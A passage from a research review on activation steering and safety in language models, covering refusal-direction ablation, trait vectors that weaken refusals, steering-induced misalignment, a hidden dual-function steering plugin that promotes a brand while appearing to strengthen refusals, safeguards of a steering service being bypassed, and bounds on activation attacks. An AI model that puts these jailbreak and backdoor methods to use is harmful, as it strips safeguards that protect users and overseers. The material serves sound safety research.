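| 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Moves it exactly to the midpoint |
| 9 | 4 | 6.5 | Moves it 4 beyond the harmless average |
| −1 | −6 | −3.5 | Moves it slightly farther towards refusal |

The account of ablation as a minimal step to the boundary fits only the first case. In the second, the probe without an offset predicts refusal for every request, including those the model answers. In this case, ablation moves activations much farther than a minimal attack would.

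At least one model, Qwen 1.8B, seems to belong to the second case. Arditi and colleagues plotted the similarity between its refusal direction and its activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The scale is marked from 0 to 0.5, which suggests that harmless instructions also lie on the positive side.

Marshall and colleagues make the general argument. Zero isn't a natural default, they say, because typical activations are often far from the origin and the usual level of a behaviour is seldom "none". They replaced ablation with

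h′ = h − (r · h) r + (r · ν) r

which sets the component to its harmless average instead of zero. In the table's second row, a harmful prompt would end at 4. They tested the idea on ten models, including one built on RWKV, a recurrent design that differs from the transformer. Plain ablation made that model produce fragments of numbers and letters, and the corrected version gave fluent text. When they inspected the activations, they found that plain ablation had been far too strong a change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, give the same reason for preferring a correction: harmless prompts may express some of the direction too, and plain ablation wipes that out.

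The probe tests by Piras and colleagues don't establish whether the boundary belongs at zero. Some of them use ROC curves, which rate a probe across all possible thresholds. Changing the offset b shifts the threshold but not the curve, so a good curve can't show that zero is the right place for the boundary. They did find that separately fitted probes, which have an offset, predicted refusal better than the difference in means. But when they moved activations exactly onto the boundaries of such probes, the attack almost never succeeded on Phi-4-15B. So even a well-placed boundary may not mark the point where the model's behaviour changes.

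The identity with DeepFool therefore describes ablation correctly but does not fully explain why it works. If zero lies between the values of r · h for refused and answered prompts, ablation is a minimal evasion of the probe. Otherwise, it works or fails for a different reason. Plotting r · h for both groups at each layer would show which of the three cases applies to a model.

### More than one direction

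One direction can be enough to switch refusal off without being the only one that does so. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a direction could cancel the effect of the others.

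They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To test each cone, they drew 256 directions from it and measured how often removing each one led to harmful answers. As a cone's dimension grew, removing its weakest directions led to harmful answers less often. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for separate directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the gain levelled off at four dimensions.

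Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. For example, s = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to r = (0.6, 0.8). Removing s from h = (10, −5) gives (1.2, 1.6), which leaves the component along r unchanged at 2. But the next layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole vector, so removing s can change how much of r they write back. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

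They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal far more than random ones, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose as more of these directions were removed together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this increase, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal. The researchers also found text suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, and these made the model comply 36 per cent of the time.

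However, the search was biased because the researchers trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had produced by steering with the difference in means. This may have limited how much the directions could differ, so the number of separate mechanisms is still unknown.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, reached a similar view by studying how refusal develops. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training against jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its replies from 0.65 to 0.05. They then compared the model's activations before and after this training, fitted a linear map to the shift, and split the map into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

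The largest direction predicted refusal and responded to harmful subject matter. Smaller ones responded to how a request was framed. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to requests that combined an imaginary scene with a demand that the reply begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. PAIR, an automated method of writing jailbreaks, often uses this combination. When the researchers removed this last direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR's prompts but still refused other kinds of jailbreak. Removing the largest direction eliminated everything the extra training had taught the model about refusing.

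This suggests that refusal depends on a main signal that several narrower detectors strengthen or weaken, rather than on a single judgement of harm. But the directions come from training that Pan and colleagues designed around particular jailbreaks. A narrow detector for PAIR may result from that choice of training data, and models may not have one when their developers release them.

### Refusal in models that reason in writing

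Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Every word of it feeds into later computation, so the text can preserve a decision to refuse even after someone has changed the activations.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. They used 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses, and steered it by pushing its activations away from the average for harmful instructions. They also controlled which chain of thought was in the model's context when it wrote its answer.

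| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original | No | 0% |
| The model's original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |

Steering reversed well under half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept. Taking the vector from the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the request raised the rate only slightly, to 43 per cent. Removing the reasoning raised it to 70 per cent, so the reasoning had been helping to maintain the refusals. Reasoning written under steering still led the model to answer 48 per cent of the requests after steering was switched off.

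Steering and the altered reasoning reinforce each other. If they acted independently, reversing 39 and 48 per cent of refusals respectively, together they would reverse about 68 per cent, but the measured figure was 94 per cent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more robust against changes to its activations alone, but this holds only while the original reasoning stays fixed or is missing. In ordinary use, steering also acts while the model writes its reasoning, and in that condition the refusals almost vanished. The low success of plain ablation on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, both reasoning models, doesn't show that reasoning protects them either. Piras and colleagues measured 57.23 per cent success on another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, and 0.60 per cent on Phi-4-15B, so something other than written reasoning must account for much of the difference between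 models.

Refusals in such models are also harder to count. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 replies by hand and found that a search for stock phrases recognised only 36 per cent of the refusals, while a separate safety model recognised 84 per cent. They used the safety model for their results. Siu and colleagues show that a search for replies beginning with "I" counts "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses a refusal that begins "Here's why I cannot help".

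The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the success rates varied with the layer the researchers steered. They also noticed that the original reasoning tended to dwell on ethical objections, which the steered reasoning left out. They didn't check whether this held in every case, or whether deleting those passages would alone change the answer.

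## Can steering towards a harmless trait weaken a model's safety?

Steering a model towards a harmless trait can make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, even if nobody meant the vector to affect refusals. The measured effects range from a few percentage points to more than 50, and steering towards some traits makes the model refuse more often instead. Researchers disagree about the cause.

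In the experiments on the refusal direction, the person steering wanted the model to stop refusing. A developer may instead steer a model to make it more agreeable or its output tidier. If the vector also weakens refusals, any user can exploit this with an ordinary prompt, without access to the activations.

### Random directions and harmless concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested vectors with no intended connection to refusal. They steered several open models with random directions, typically 1,000 per model. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, most of which represent ordinary concepts. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply was harmful.

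The 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent. The average over all 100 requests was 4.6 per cent for a Llama model and 3.8 per cent for a Qwen model. The first version, from September 2025, reported 17 and 10 per cent, but the researchers used much longer vectors in those runs. Even the shorter vectors were comparable in length to the activations themselves, so adding them is not like adding faint noise to a photograph.

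Features for harmless concepts were about as damaging as random directions. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal. That count depends heavily on the number of requests, because each one gives a feature another chance. If every feature had a 1.7 per cent chance of breaking each request, independently of the others, the share that broke at least one of 100 would be

1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

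With only ten requests, the count for the same features would be about 160 instead of 820. So nearly any feature can occasionally break a refusal, but this doesn't mean that most features disable refusal.

A stricter count includes only features that broke at least five requests. This count is 353 in the paper's main text but 668 in a figure caption. The caption also had 668 in the first version, so the researchers probably forgot to update it, and 353 is the better figure. On the same model, 387 of 1,000 random directions broke at least five requests.

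A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request usually failed on others. The most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests. When a feature worked on a request in one category, its chance of working on a random request from another category was often close to the average for all features. The only pattern was that features which worked in the hardest categories were somewhat more likely to work in easier ones.

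This makes features hard to screen before use. A feature that breaks the model's safety on 4 per cent of requests has about a two-in-three chance of passing a test of ten requests (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Passing would also be weak evidence about requests outside the test.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried one feature, labelled "brand identity", through a public steering service run by the company Goodfire. With the service's default settings, Llama 3.1 8B complied with all five harmful requests shown in the paper. Some replies gave the harmful content after a disclaimer, and others presented it as fiction. The researchers had picked a feature they already knew to be effective, so the examples show that the problem can occur in a real service, but not how often.

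Vectors that each work on one request can also be combined into one that works on more requests. When tested on requests not used to make them, the combined vectors produced on average about four times as many harmful answers as random steering. The results varied widely between models: the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent for Falcon3 7B, but for Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector produced fewer harmful answers than random steering.

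### Trait vectors and simple prompt attacks

Developers are more likely to steer with a vector built for a particular trait than with a random one. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested nine trait vectors on six models: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four versions of Qwen2.5. The traits included openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to invent facts. To build each vector, the researchers gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once with an answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer, then averaged the differences in activations.

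The JailbreakBench prompts took three forms. Some contained only the request. Others added an instruction to begin the reply with a given sentence of agreement, and the rest added a ban on apologies, disclaimers and other typical refusal language. These two additions are weak, well-known attacks that anyone can type.

Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, which is unsurprising because both make a model more accommodating. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it, so a trait's name doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it roughly reversed the effect.

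In the most striking case, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the requests without steering or a prompt attack. Steering towards a trait labelled "self-awareness" raised this to 42 per cent, and adding a simple prompt attack raised it to 80 per cent. These figures don't include the success rate of the prompt attack alone, so they don't show how much of the 80 per cent came from steering.

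The 42 per cent is also exceptional. Li and colleagues describe changes without a prompt attack as typically smaller than 15 points, and for Qwen 14B the average change across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. The average was 20.6 points when the prompt included an instruction about how to begin the reply. For most trait vectors, the main danger is that they make weak prompt attacks more effective. For example, Qwen 14B refused to explain how to counterfeit money when the researchers steered it towards sycophancy and asked directly, and when they used either prompt attack without steering. It complied when they combined steering with either attack.

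Vectors that lower attack success can make a model less useful. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON output

Xiong and colleagues measured both the benefits and the harms of steering. They built one vector to reduce needless refusals, using only harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant reply and a refusal. They built another to make models answer in JSON, a strict data format that programs can read, by comparing prompts with and without a request for JSON. They tested both vectors on three models.

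The table shows the gains alongside the change in refusals on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests given here without a prompt attack. A language model trained for SorryBench judged whether the harmful requests were refused.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance steering | 6% | 0% | 1% |
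| Valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, JSON steering | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| Harmful requests refused, unsteered | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Harmful requests refused, compliance steering | 83% | 30% | 68% |
| Harmful requests refused, JSON steering | 86% | 83% | 85% |

Compliance steering did more harm than good in Llama-3 8B, which already refused almost no harmless requests and lost most of its refusals of harmful ones. Gemma 7B benefited much more because it had refused 18 per cent of harmless requests before steering, but it also refused far fewer harmful requests afterwards.

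JSON steering is a better test of this than compliance steering because the format has nothing to do with harm. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by reversing the direction that separates refusals from compliant replies, so it was always likely to affect harmful requests too. JSON steering worsened results on SorryBench by only 3 to 5 points. On HarmBench, however, it took Llama-2 7B from answering none of 400 harmful requests to answering 11.5 per cent. Compliance steering raised the rate for Llama-3 8B from 2 to 38.5 per cent on the same requests.

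The researchers then attacked the steered models with prompts alone, as an outside user could. The main attack, CoP, automatically combines several persuasion strategies and rewrites a request in response to the model's replies. It succeeded on 77 per cent of requests against the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 88.75 per cent with JSON steering, and 95 per cent with compliance steering.

The same model was more resistant to two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, but steering weakened that resistance too. PAIR's success rate rose from 10 per cent to 14 with JSON steering and 20 with compliance steering. The success rate of TAP, which searches a branching tree of candidate prompts, rose from 20 per cent to 26 with JSON steering and 34 with compliance steering. But these tests used only 50 requests, so the increases with JSON steering amount to two extra successes for PAIR and three for TAP, and could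 easily be due to chance.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the effect?

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to geometry. A trait vector v may point partly against the refusal direction r, which weakens refusal, or partly along it, which strengthens refusal. They measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between v and r. They summarised each vector's effect as

slope = (A(1.5) − A(−1.5)) / 3

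where A(m) is the attack success rate, in per cent, after adding m times v. For each model, they then fitted a straight line to the nine vectors.

For prompts that dictated the start of the reply, overlap explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in slope in five of the six models. On the fitted line for Qwen 7B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 to r has a slope 12.5 points higher than a vector at right angles to r, which adds up to 37.5 points as m goes from −1.5 to 1.5. In the sixth model, Qwen 3B, overlap explained only 2 per cent of the variation for this attack, although it explained 66 per cent for requests without an attack.

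The correlation is based on only nine vectors per model and doesn't establish a cause, so Li and colleagues removed the component along r from each trait vector and steered again. The changes in attack success shrank by an average of 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model, but they should have disappeared if overlap with r were the whole cause. To explain the remaining changes, the researchers suggest that the vectors still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

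The formula for the slope offers another explanation. Suppose that the attack success rate is roughly

A(m) = A₀ + pm + qm²

Then A(1.5) − A(−1.5) = 3p, so the slope equals p and q drops out. For example, if adding a vector and subtracting it both raise attack success from 4 to 14 per cent, the slope is zero. The straight-line fit therefore captures only the part of the effect that reverses when the vector's sign is reversed, whereas the average change after removing r includes the whole effect. Overlap could predict the part that reverses almost perfectly and still leave much of the total effect unexplained.

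Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the 30 features that had broken the most requests. The average similarity was 0.027. A random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, typically has a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so these features were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Of the seven most effective, four had a slightly positive similarity and three a slightly negative one. An overlap of −0.027 would raise attack success by about one point at Li and colleagues' strongest setting, based on the line they fitted for Qwen 7B without a prompt attack, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' best feature broke 35 requests in 100. The gap is large, though the two studies used different models and scales of strength.

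The weak carry-over between requests is further evidence against a single refusal direction as the cause here. Suppose that the model refuses whenever a linear score φ(h) = w · h + b is positive. Adding a fixed vector gives

φ(h + αv) = φ(h) + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for every request, so a vector that breaks one request also breaks every request with a lower score. If three requests have scores of 1, 2 and 5, a vector that lowers each score by 3 breaks the first two. Features that broke hard requests would therefore break nearly all the easy ones, but Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency to do so. They suggest, but did not test, that the vectors interfere with nonlinear parts of the network.

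The length of the steering vectors may contribute to the loss of safety. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. If someone adds a perpendicular vector as long as the original, the sum is √2 times as long, and rescaling shrinks every original component to 71 per cent of its size, including any component that promotes refusal. This could bring many requests closer to being answered. Length can't be the whole explanation, because random vectors of equal length would all shrink that component by about the same amount, yet different vectors made the model comply with different requests.

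Differences between the vectors can reconcile most of these results. Trait vectors vary in how much they overlap with the refusal direction, so overlap can predict which ones weaken refusal. Random directions and the most harmful features hardly overlap with it, so something else must determine which of them weaken refusal. The removal test also fits this view, since trait vectors kept most of their effect without their component along r.

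It is harder to tell whether a vector's strength matters as much as its type, because nobody has compared both types at equal length on the same model. Qwen2.5 7B would be convenient for this, as both groups used it. Researchers could also add and subtract each vector. If overlap causes the effect, one sign should weaken refusal and the other strengthen it, whereas general disruption should weaken refusal either way.

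### The first words of the reply

Xiong and colleagues focus on when steering acts. They build on the hypothesis that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. The probability of a whole reply to a given request can be split into two factors:

P(reply) = P(first k tokens) × P(rest, given the first k tokens)

A reply that begins with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, but a refusal follows less naturally from an opening bracket, as in JSON. Steering may therefore need to change only the opening, since the model then continues in the same manner.

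To test this, the researchers took 125 harmful replies written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at each position. The difference was largest for the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits their explanation, but both models were given the same harmful reply. After a few words of compliance, even the unsteered model would assign a higher probability to further compliance, so the difference should shrink whatever the cause. The researchers also used KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities changed but not whether they moved from refusal towards compliance.

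Their second piece of evidence is a two-dimensional map of prompt activations from Llama-3 8B. Under compliance steering, 60.8 per cent of harmful prompts fell on the "harmless" side of a boundary, and under JSON steering 58.2 per cent did. Yet refusals on SorryBench fell to 30 per cent with compliance steering and only to 83 per cent with JSON steering, so crossing this boundary poorly predicts whether the model will refuse. Xiong and colleagues treat the map as an illustration, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances.

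The first-token and overlap explanations are compatible. A vector that points against the refusal direction could make a refusal less likely, and the change would first appear in the opening words. Xiong and colleagues describe the shift in activations with the same formula, α(w · v). A vector for JSON could instead change the opening directly, without weakening the model's representation of the request as harmful. Steering only the opening, or only the text after it, would help distinguish these possibilities.

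### Steering and broader misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow bad habit could make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In their best-known case, they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect.

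Researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming prompts and averaged the difference in activations. Adding a multiple of this difference to the original model made it answer harmful requests unrelated to code. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0–2.9 per cent to 11.2–57.5 per cent across six models. For the main model, Qwen3.5 27B, harmful answers appeared in all 16 categories of StrongREJECT and a second test set. Steering vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also had broad effects.

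Such a vector comes from training on bad examples, so its origin isn't harmless. Vectors from training on secure code didn't produce comparable increases, so the content of the training mattered. Cao and colleagues suggest that differences in construction may explain why their vector worked across many categories, while the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested did not. They steered only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens. This brief steering worked, which fits the idea that the start of a reply matters most, but it could also have worked by affecting how the model read the prompt.

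The results depended heavily on steering strength. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B, the share of harmful, coherent replies was 0.32 per cent when the researchers added the difference at its natural size, and it rose to 37.38 per cent at a larger multiple. At the largest multiple it fell to zero, but only 4 of the 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so the fall doesn't mean the model had become safe again.

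Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. Their steered models gave more harmful answers, but they had received an amplified version of the change that fine-tuning made. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 2.24 to 0.64 per cent, while steering raised it to 20.45 per cent. Since the fine-tuned model rarely answered these requests, the vector can't simply have transferred a tendency to answer them. The amplification may have disrupted refusal in some other way.

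StrongREJECT consists of direct harmful requests, so the results mainly show that refusal broke down across many subjects, which is narrower than emergent misalignment in the original sense. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests and reveal the problem in open-ended conversation, for example in its views about power. In earlier work closer to the original idea, Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors for writing vulnerable code could also produce harmful replies to unrelated open-ended prompts.

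### How much the results depend on the judge

All these studies rely on automated judges because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies. Xiong and colleagues ran two judges on SorryBench and got very different results. A small classifier trained to detect refusals counted 25 per cent of the unsteered Llama-3 8B's replies as refusals, while the language model trained for SorryBench counted 86 per cent. With compliance steering, the refusal rate fell to 11 per cent according to the classifier and 30 per cent according to the language model, drops of 14 and 56 percentage points.

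By both judges' counts, every model refused less often after steering with either vector, but the size of the drop and the ranking of the models depend on the judge. Compliance steering damaged Gemma 7B most by the small classifier's count, with a drop of 32 points, but Llama-3 8B most by the other judge's count. Xiong and colleagues also used the small classifier to measure needless refusals of harmless requests. If it misses many of Llama-3 8B's refusals, the unsteered model may have refused more than 2 per cent of harmless requests, and the benefit of steering may be larger than it appears.

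Korznikov and colleagues checked their judge against human labels. For each of the 100 requests, they took one reply that the judge had called harmful, and people agreed in 94 cases. They didn't measure how many harmful replies the judge had missed, so the true rates could be higher. False alarms matter more for the count of 817 features, because a single wrong verdict is enough to add a feature.

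The studies also treat incoherent replies differently. Korznikov and colleagues count them as safe, while Li and colleagues leave them out of the total. If a steered model gives 100 replies, of which 8 are harmful and 20 incoherent, the first method gives a harmful rate of 8 per cent and the second gives 10 per cent. The difference was small for Li and colleagues, since nearly all their tests had fewer than 5 per cent incoherent replies, but it grows with stronger steering.

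## Who can reach a model's activations, and how much control does that give?

Anyone who downloads an open model can change its activations at will, while a commercial chatbot's users can change them only through their prompts. Steering services, retrieval systems that insert vectors, and uploaded images give intermediate levels of access. In small models, someone who can set the activations of a single token can determine dozens of tokens of output.

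### Running the model yourself

Someone who has a model's weights runs every step of the computation, so they can read and overwrite the residual stream at any layer. Steering research therefore relies almost entirely on open models. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, also examined closed models but left them out of its steering experiments because their activations weren't available.

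A model's size doesn't prevent a group with enough hardware from steering its activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes steering Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight reasoning model, in the middle of its chain of thought. According to slides that IBM Research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, the usual version of vLLM, a package for running models efficiently, can't steer activations. The same slides present an add-on that can, so this limitation is inconvenient but doesn't prevent steering.

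Someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy of a model can steer it, but they can also fine-tune its weights. The other routes matter more for security because they let one person change the activations of a model that somebody else runs or relies on.

### Steering files from strangers

A steering vector is a small file, and platforms such as Hugging Face host many ready-made ones. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries and distribution platforms for such files. They found no digital signatures or hash checks, which would reveal tampering. The plugins could read and write the residual stream at any layer, and nothing monitored this access.

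The researchers then built a plugin with two functions. It strengthened refusals of harmful requests, as its description promised, but it also promoted a chosen brand when users asked for shopping advice. In simplified notation, it computes

h′ = h + α(g · v_brand + (1 − g) · v_refusal)

where g is either 1 or 0. A small network reads the current activations and sets g to 1 for a shopping question and to 0 for a harmful request. A user who tests the plugin on harmful requests therefore sees only the advertised function.

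Yan and colleagues tested the plugin on five models, using six brands from three kinds of business. At best, the hidden function succeeded in 97.8 per cent of cases, and the models kept refusing harmful requests at a high rate. The experiment shows that such a plugin can work, but it doesn't measure how often people publish one.

Many of these files use pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone loads the file. An attacker who can run code on the victim's computer may not need a subtle steering vector, so steering is probably the smaller danger with pickle files.

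### Services that let customers steer

A steering service changes a model's activations on a customer's behalf. Goodfire ran one called Ember, which offered models including Llama 3.3 70B, and listed Rakuten and Apollo Research among its early users. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with harmful content, filtered the model's inputs and outputs, and required safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features.

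Despite these safeguards, Korznikov and colleagues broke refusals with the "brand identity" feature. The filter for harmful features didn't remove it because it seemed harmless, and the output filter didn't block the harmful replies.

The researchers' combined vectors raise a broader problem for services that accept customers' own vectors. The researchers could build one just by steering the model and reading its replies, without weights, gradients or output probabilities, so hiding the weights would not prevent the attack. A fixed menu of features gives customers less freedom, but the "brand identity" case shows that a menu can still contain a harmful option.

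Goodfire has reduced public access of this kind by deprecating its demonstration interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Neuronpedia, a public platform for studying the internal workings of models, offers steering with a limit of 240 requests per hour. It also lets users upload a vector and apply it to a hosted copy of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma is an open model, so the service mainly saves users the trouble of running it themselves.

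Steering access would let customers steer a closed model, which they can't download. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Beta Steering API offers developers a sneak peek* that Anthropic was offering interested developers access to a subset of Claude's internal features. Anthropic described the service as research not intended for production use, and said it might change or end the service at any time.

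Developers may also steer their own products, which can make prompt attacks more effective, as the vectors for compliance and JSON output did. An outsider who exploits this doesn't need to know that the developer is steering the model. How much this matters in practice depends on how many commercial models run with a steering vector, which outsiders usually can't tell. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where they add it.

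### Retrieval systems that insert vectors

Retrieval systems look up documents that might help a model answer a question, and many paste the retrieved passages into the prompt as text. Fort points to a different design (Borgeaud et al., 2022), which encodes the passages as vectors and passes them to the model without turning them back into tokens. Whoever controls the retrieval pipeline in such a system can write activations directly.

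Planting a document in a retrieval system's collection gives an attacker much less control than inserting vectors directly, because the system's encoder still turns the text into vectors. To insert arbitrary vectors, the attacker would have to tamper with the stored vectors or the encoder, and someone who has broken in that far can probably do other damage. Fort raised the possibility of attacking retrieval systems with inserted vectors because his experiments on language models suggested that a few such vectors could control a long stretch of output, but he didn't attack a working retrieval system.

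### How much text one vector can control

Fort used eight small models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each test, he drew a random sequence of tokens as the context and another random sequence, t tokens long, as the target. The attacker could change the activations of the first a tokens of the context, just after the embedding layer, to try to make the model continue the context with exactly the target.

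He found the perturbation by gradient descent, as an attacker would for an image. If h stands for the context's activations and T₁, T₂, … for the target tokens, the search minimises

−(1/t) · Σᵢ log P(Tᵢ | h + δ, T₁ … Tᵢ₋₁)

over δ, which is zero outside the first a tokens. The sum runs over all t target tokens, so the same δ has to make every one of them likely in turn. The attack succeeds if the model, always choosing its most probable next token, writes out the target.

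Short targets are easy to force and long ones are not. Fort fitted a curve to the success rate for each a and took the target length at which it fell to 50 per cent. This length grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

t = κa

The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control by changing one token's activations. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, κ was 24.2, so an attacker who changed the activations of two tokens could control about 48 tokens of output.

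Fort also made the task harder in two ways. He let the attacker change only a fraction f of the entries in each vector, and he required a single perturbation to force n different targets in n different contexts. The law then becomes

t = κfa/n

In the 70-million-parameter model, a perturbation to one token's activations should control only about three tokens in each context if it has to work in eight contexts. This is closer to ordinary steering, where one vector has to work for many prompts, though a steering vector is meant to change behaviour in general rather than produce exact words.

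To compare models with different vector widths, Fort counted bits. A vector with d entries of p bits each gives the attacker dp bits to choose. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, so κ tokens take κ log₂V. He calls the ratio the attack resistance:

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

The 70-million-parameter model has 512 entries per vector, stored with 16 bits each, and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Since log₂(50,304) is about 15.62,

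χ = (512 × 16) / (24.2 × 15.62) = 8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7

The attacker has to control about 21.7 bits of input to control each bit of output. If each input bit could control one output bit, χ would be 1, and an attacker could use a single vector to control about 524 tokens instead of 24.

| Model | Parameters | Vector width d | Output tokens per attacked token, κ | Input bits per output bit, χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
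| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

In his abstract, Fort calls χ "remarkably constant" at about 16 to 25. That roughly fits the five Pythia models, but across all eight models the highest value is more than three times the lowest. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size, width and vocabulary, yet κ is almost twice as high for Phi-1.5, so vector width can't be the only factor. Fort still sees the results as support for his view that adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the dimensions of input and output.

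The paper gives two values of κ for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, 119.2 ± 2.9 (119.0 in a caption) and 128.4 ± 3.7. The higher value appears with the experiments that also varied the fraction of entries the attacker controls. If the two estimates were independent, they would differ by just under two standard errors. Using 119.2 instead of 128.4 would raise χ for this model from 16.3 to 17.6, which would not change the argument.

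### Changing tokens instead of activations

Fort repeated the attack on the 70-million-parameter model by replacing tokens. He went through the first *a* positions of a 40-token context one at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the one that made the target most likely. Forcing one target token half the time took 11.7 replaced tokens on average, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4.

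Fort summarises his results as 0.12 output tokens per replaced token, or about eight replacements per output token. This matches the results for two and four target tokens, but the result for one target token, 0.085, is the most precise of the three. The usual weighting by precision would give an average of about 0.093, or nearly 11 replacements per output token. Fort seems to have given the most weight to the least precise estimate.

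By either average, one token's activations control at least 200 times as much output as one replaced token. If control scaled with the number of bits an attacker chooses, the factor would be about 525, since a vector has 8,192 bits and a token only 15.6. Replacing tokens is therefore more efficient per bit. With Fort's average, an attacker needs 8.3 input bits to control one output bit by replacing tokens, compared with 21.7 by changing activations.

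Fort suggests that tokens work better per bit because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. He also doubts that the model uses all 16 bits in each vector entry. If only about six mattered, the two attacks would be equally efficient per bit.

### Attacks from far back in the context

An inserted document or picture may sit thousands of tokens before the reply. Fort measured the effect of distance by putting random tokens between the attacked token and the target in the 70-million-parameter model. The attack multiplier did not visibly drop over the first 100 tokens. It then fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, reaching about 8 after 2,000 tokens, which nearly filled the model's context window.

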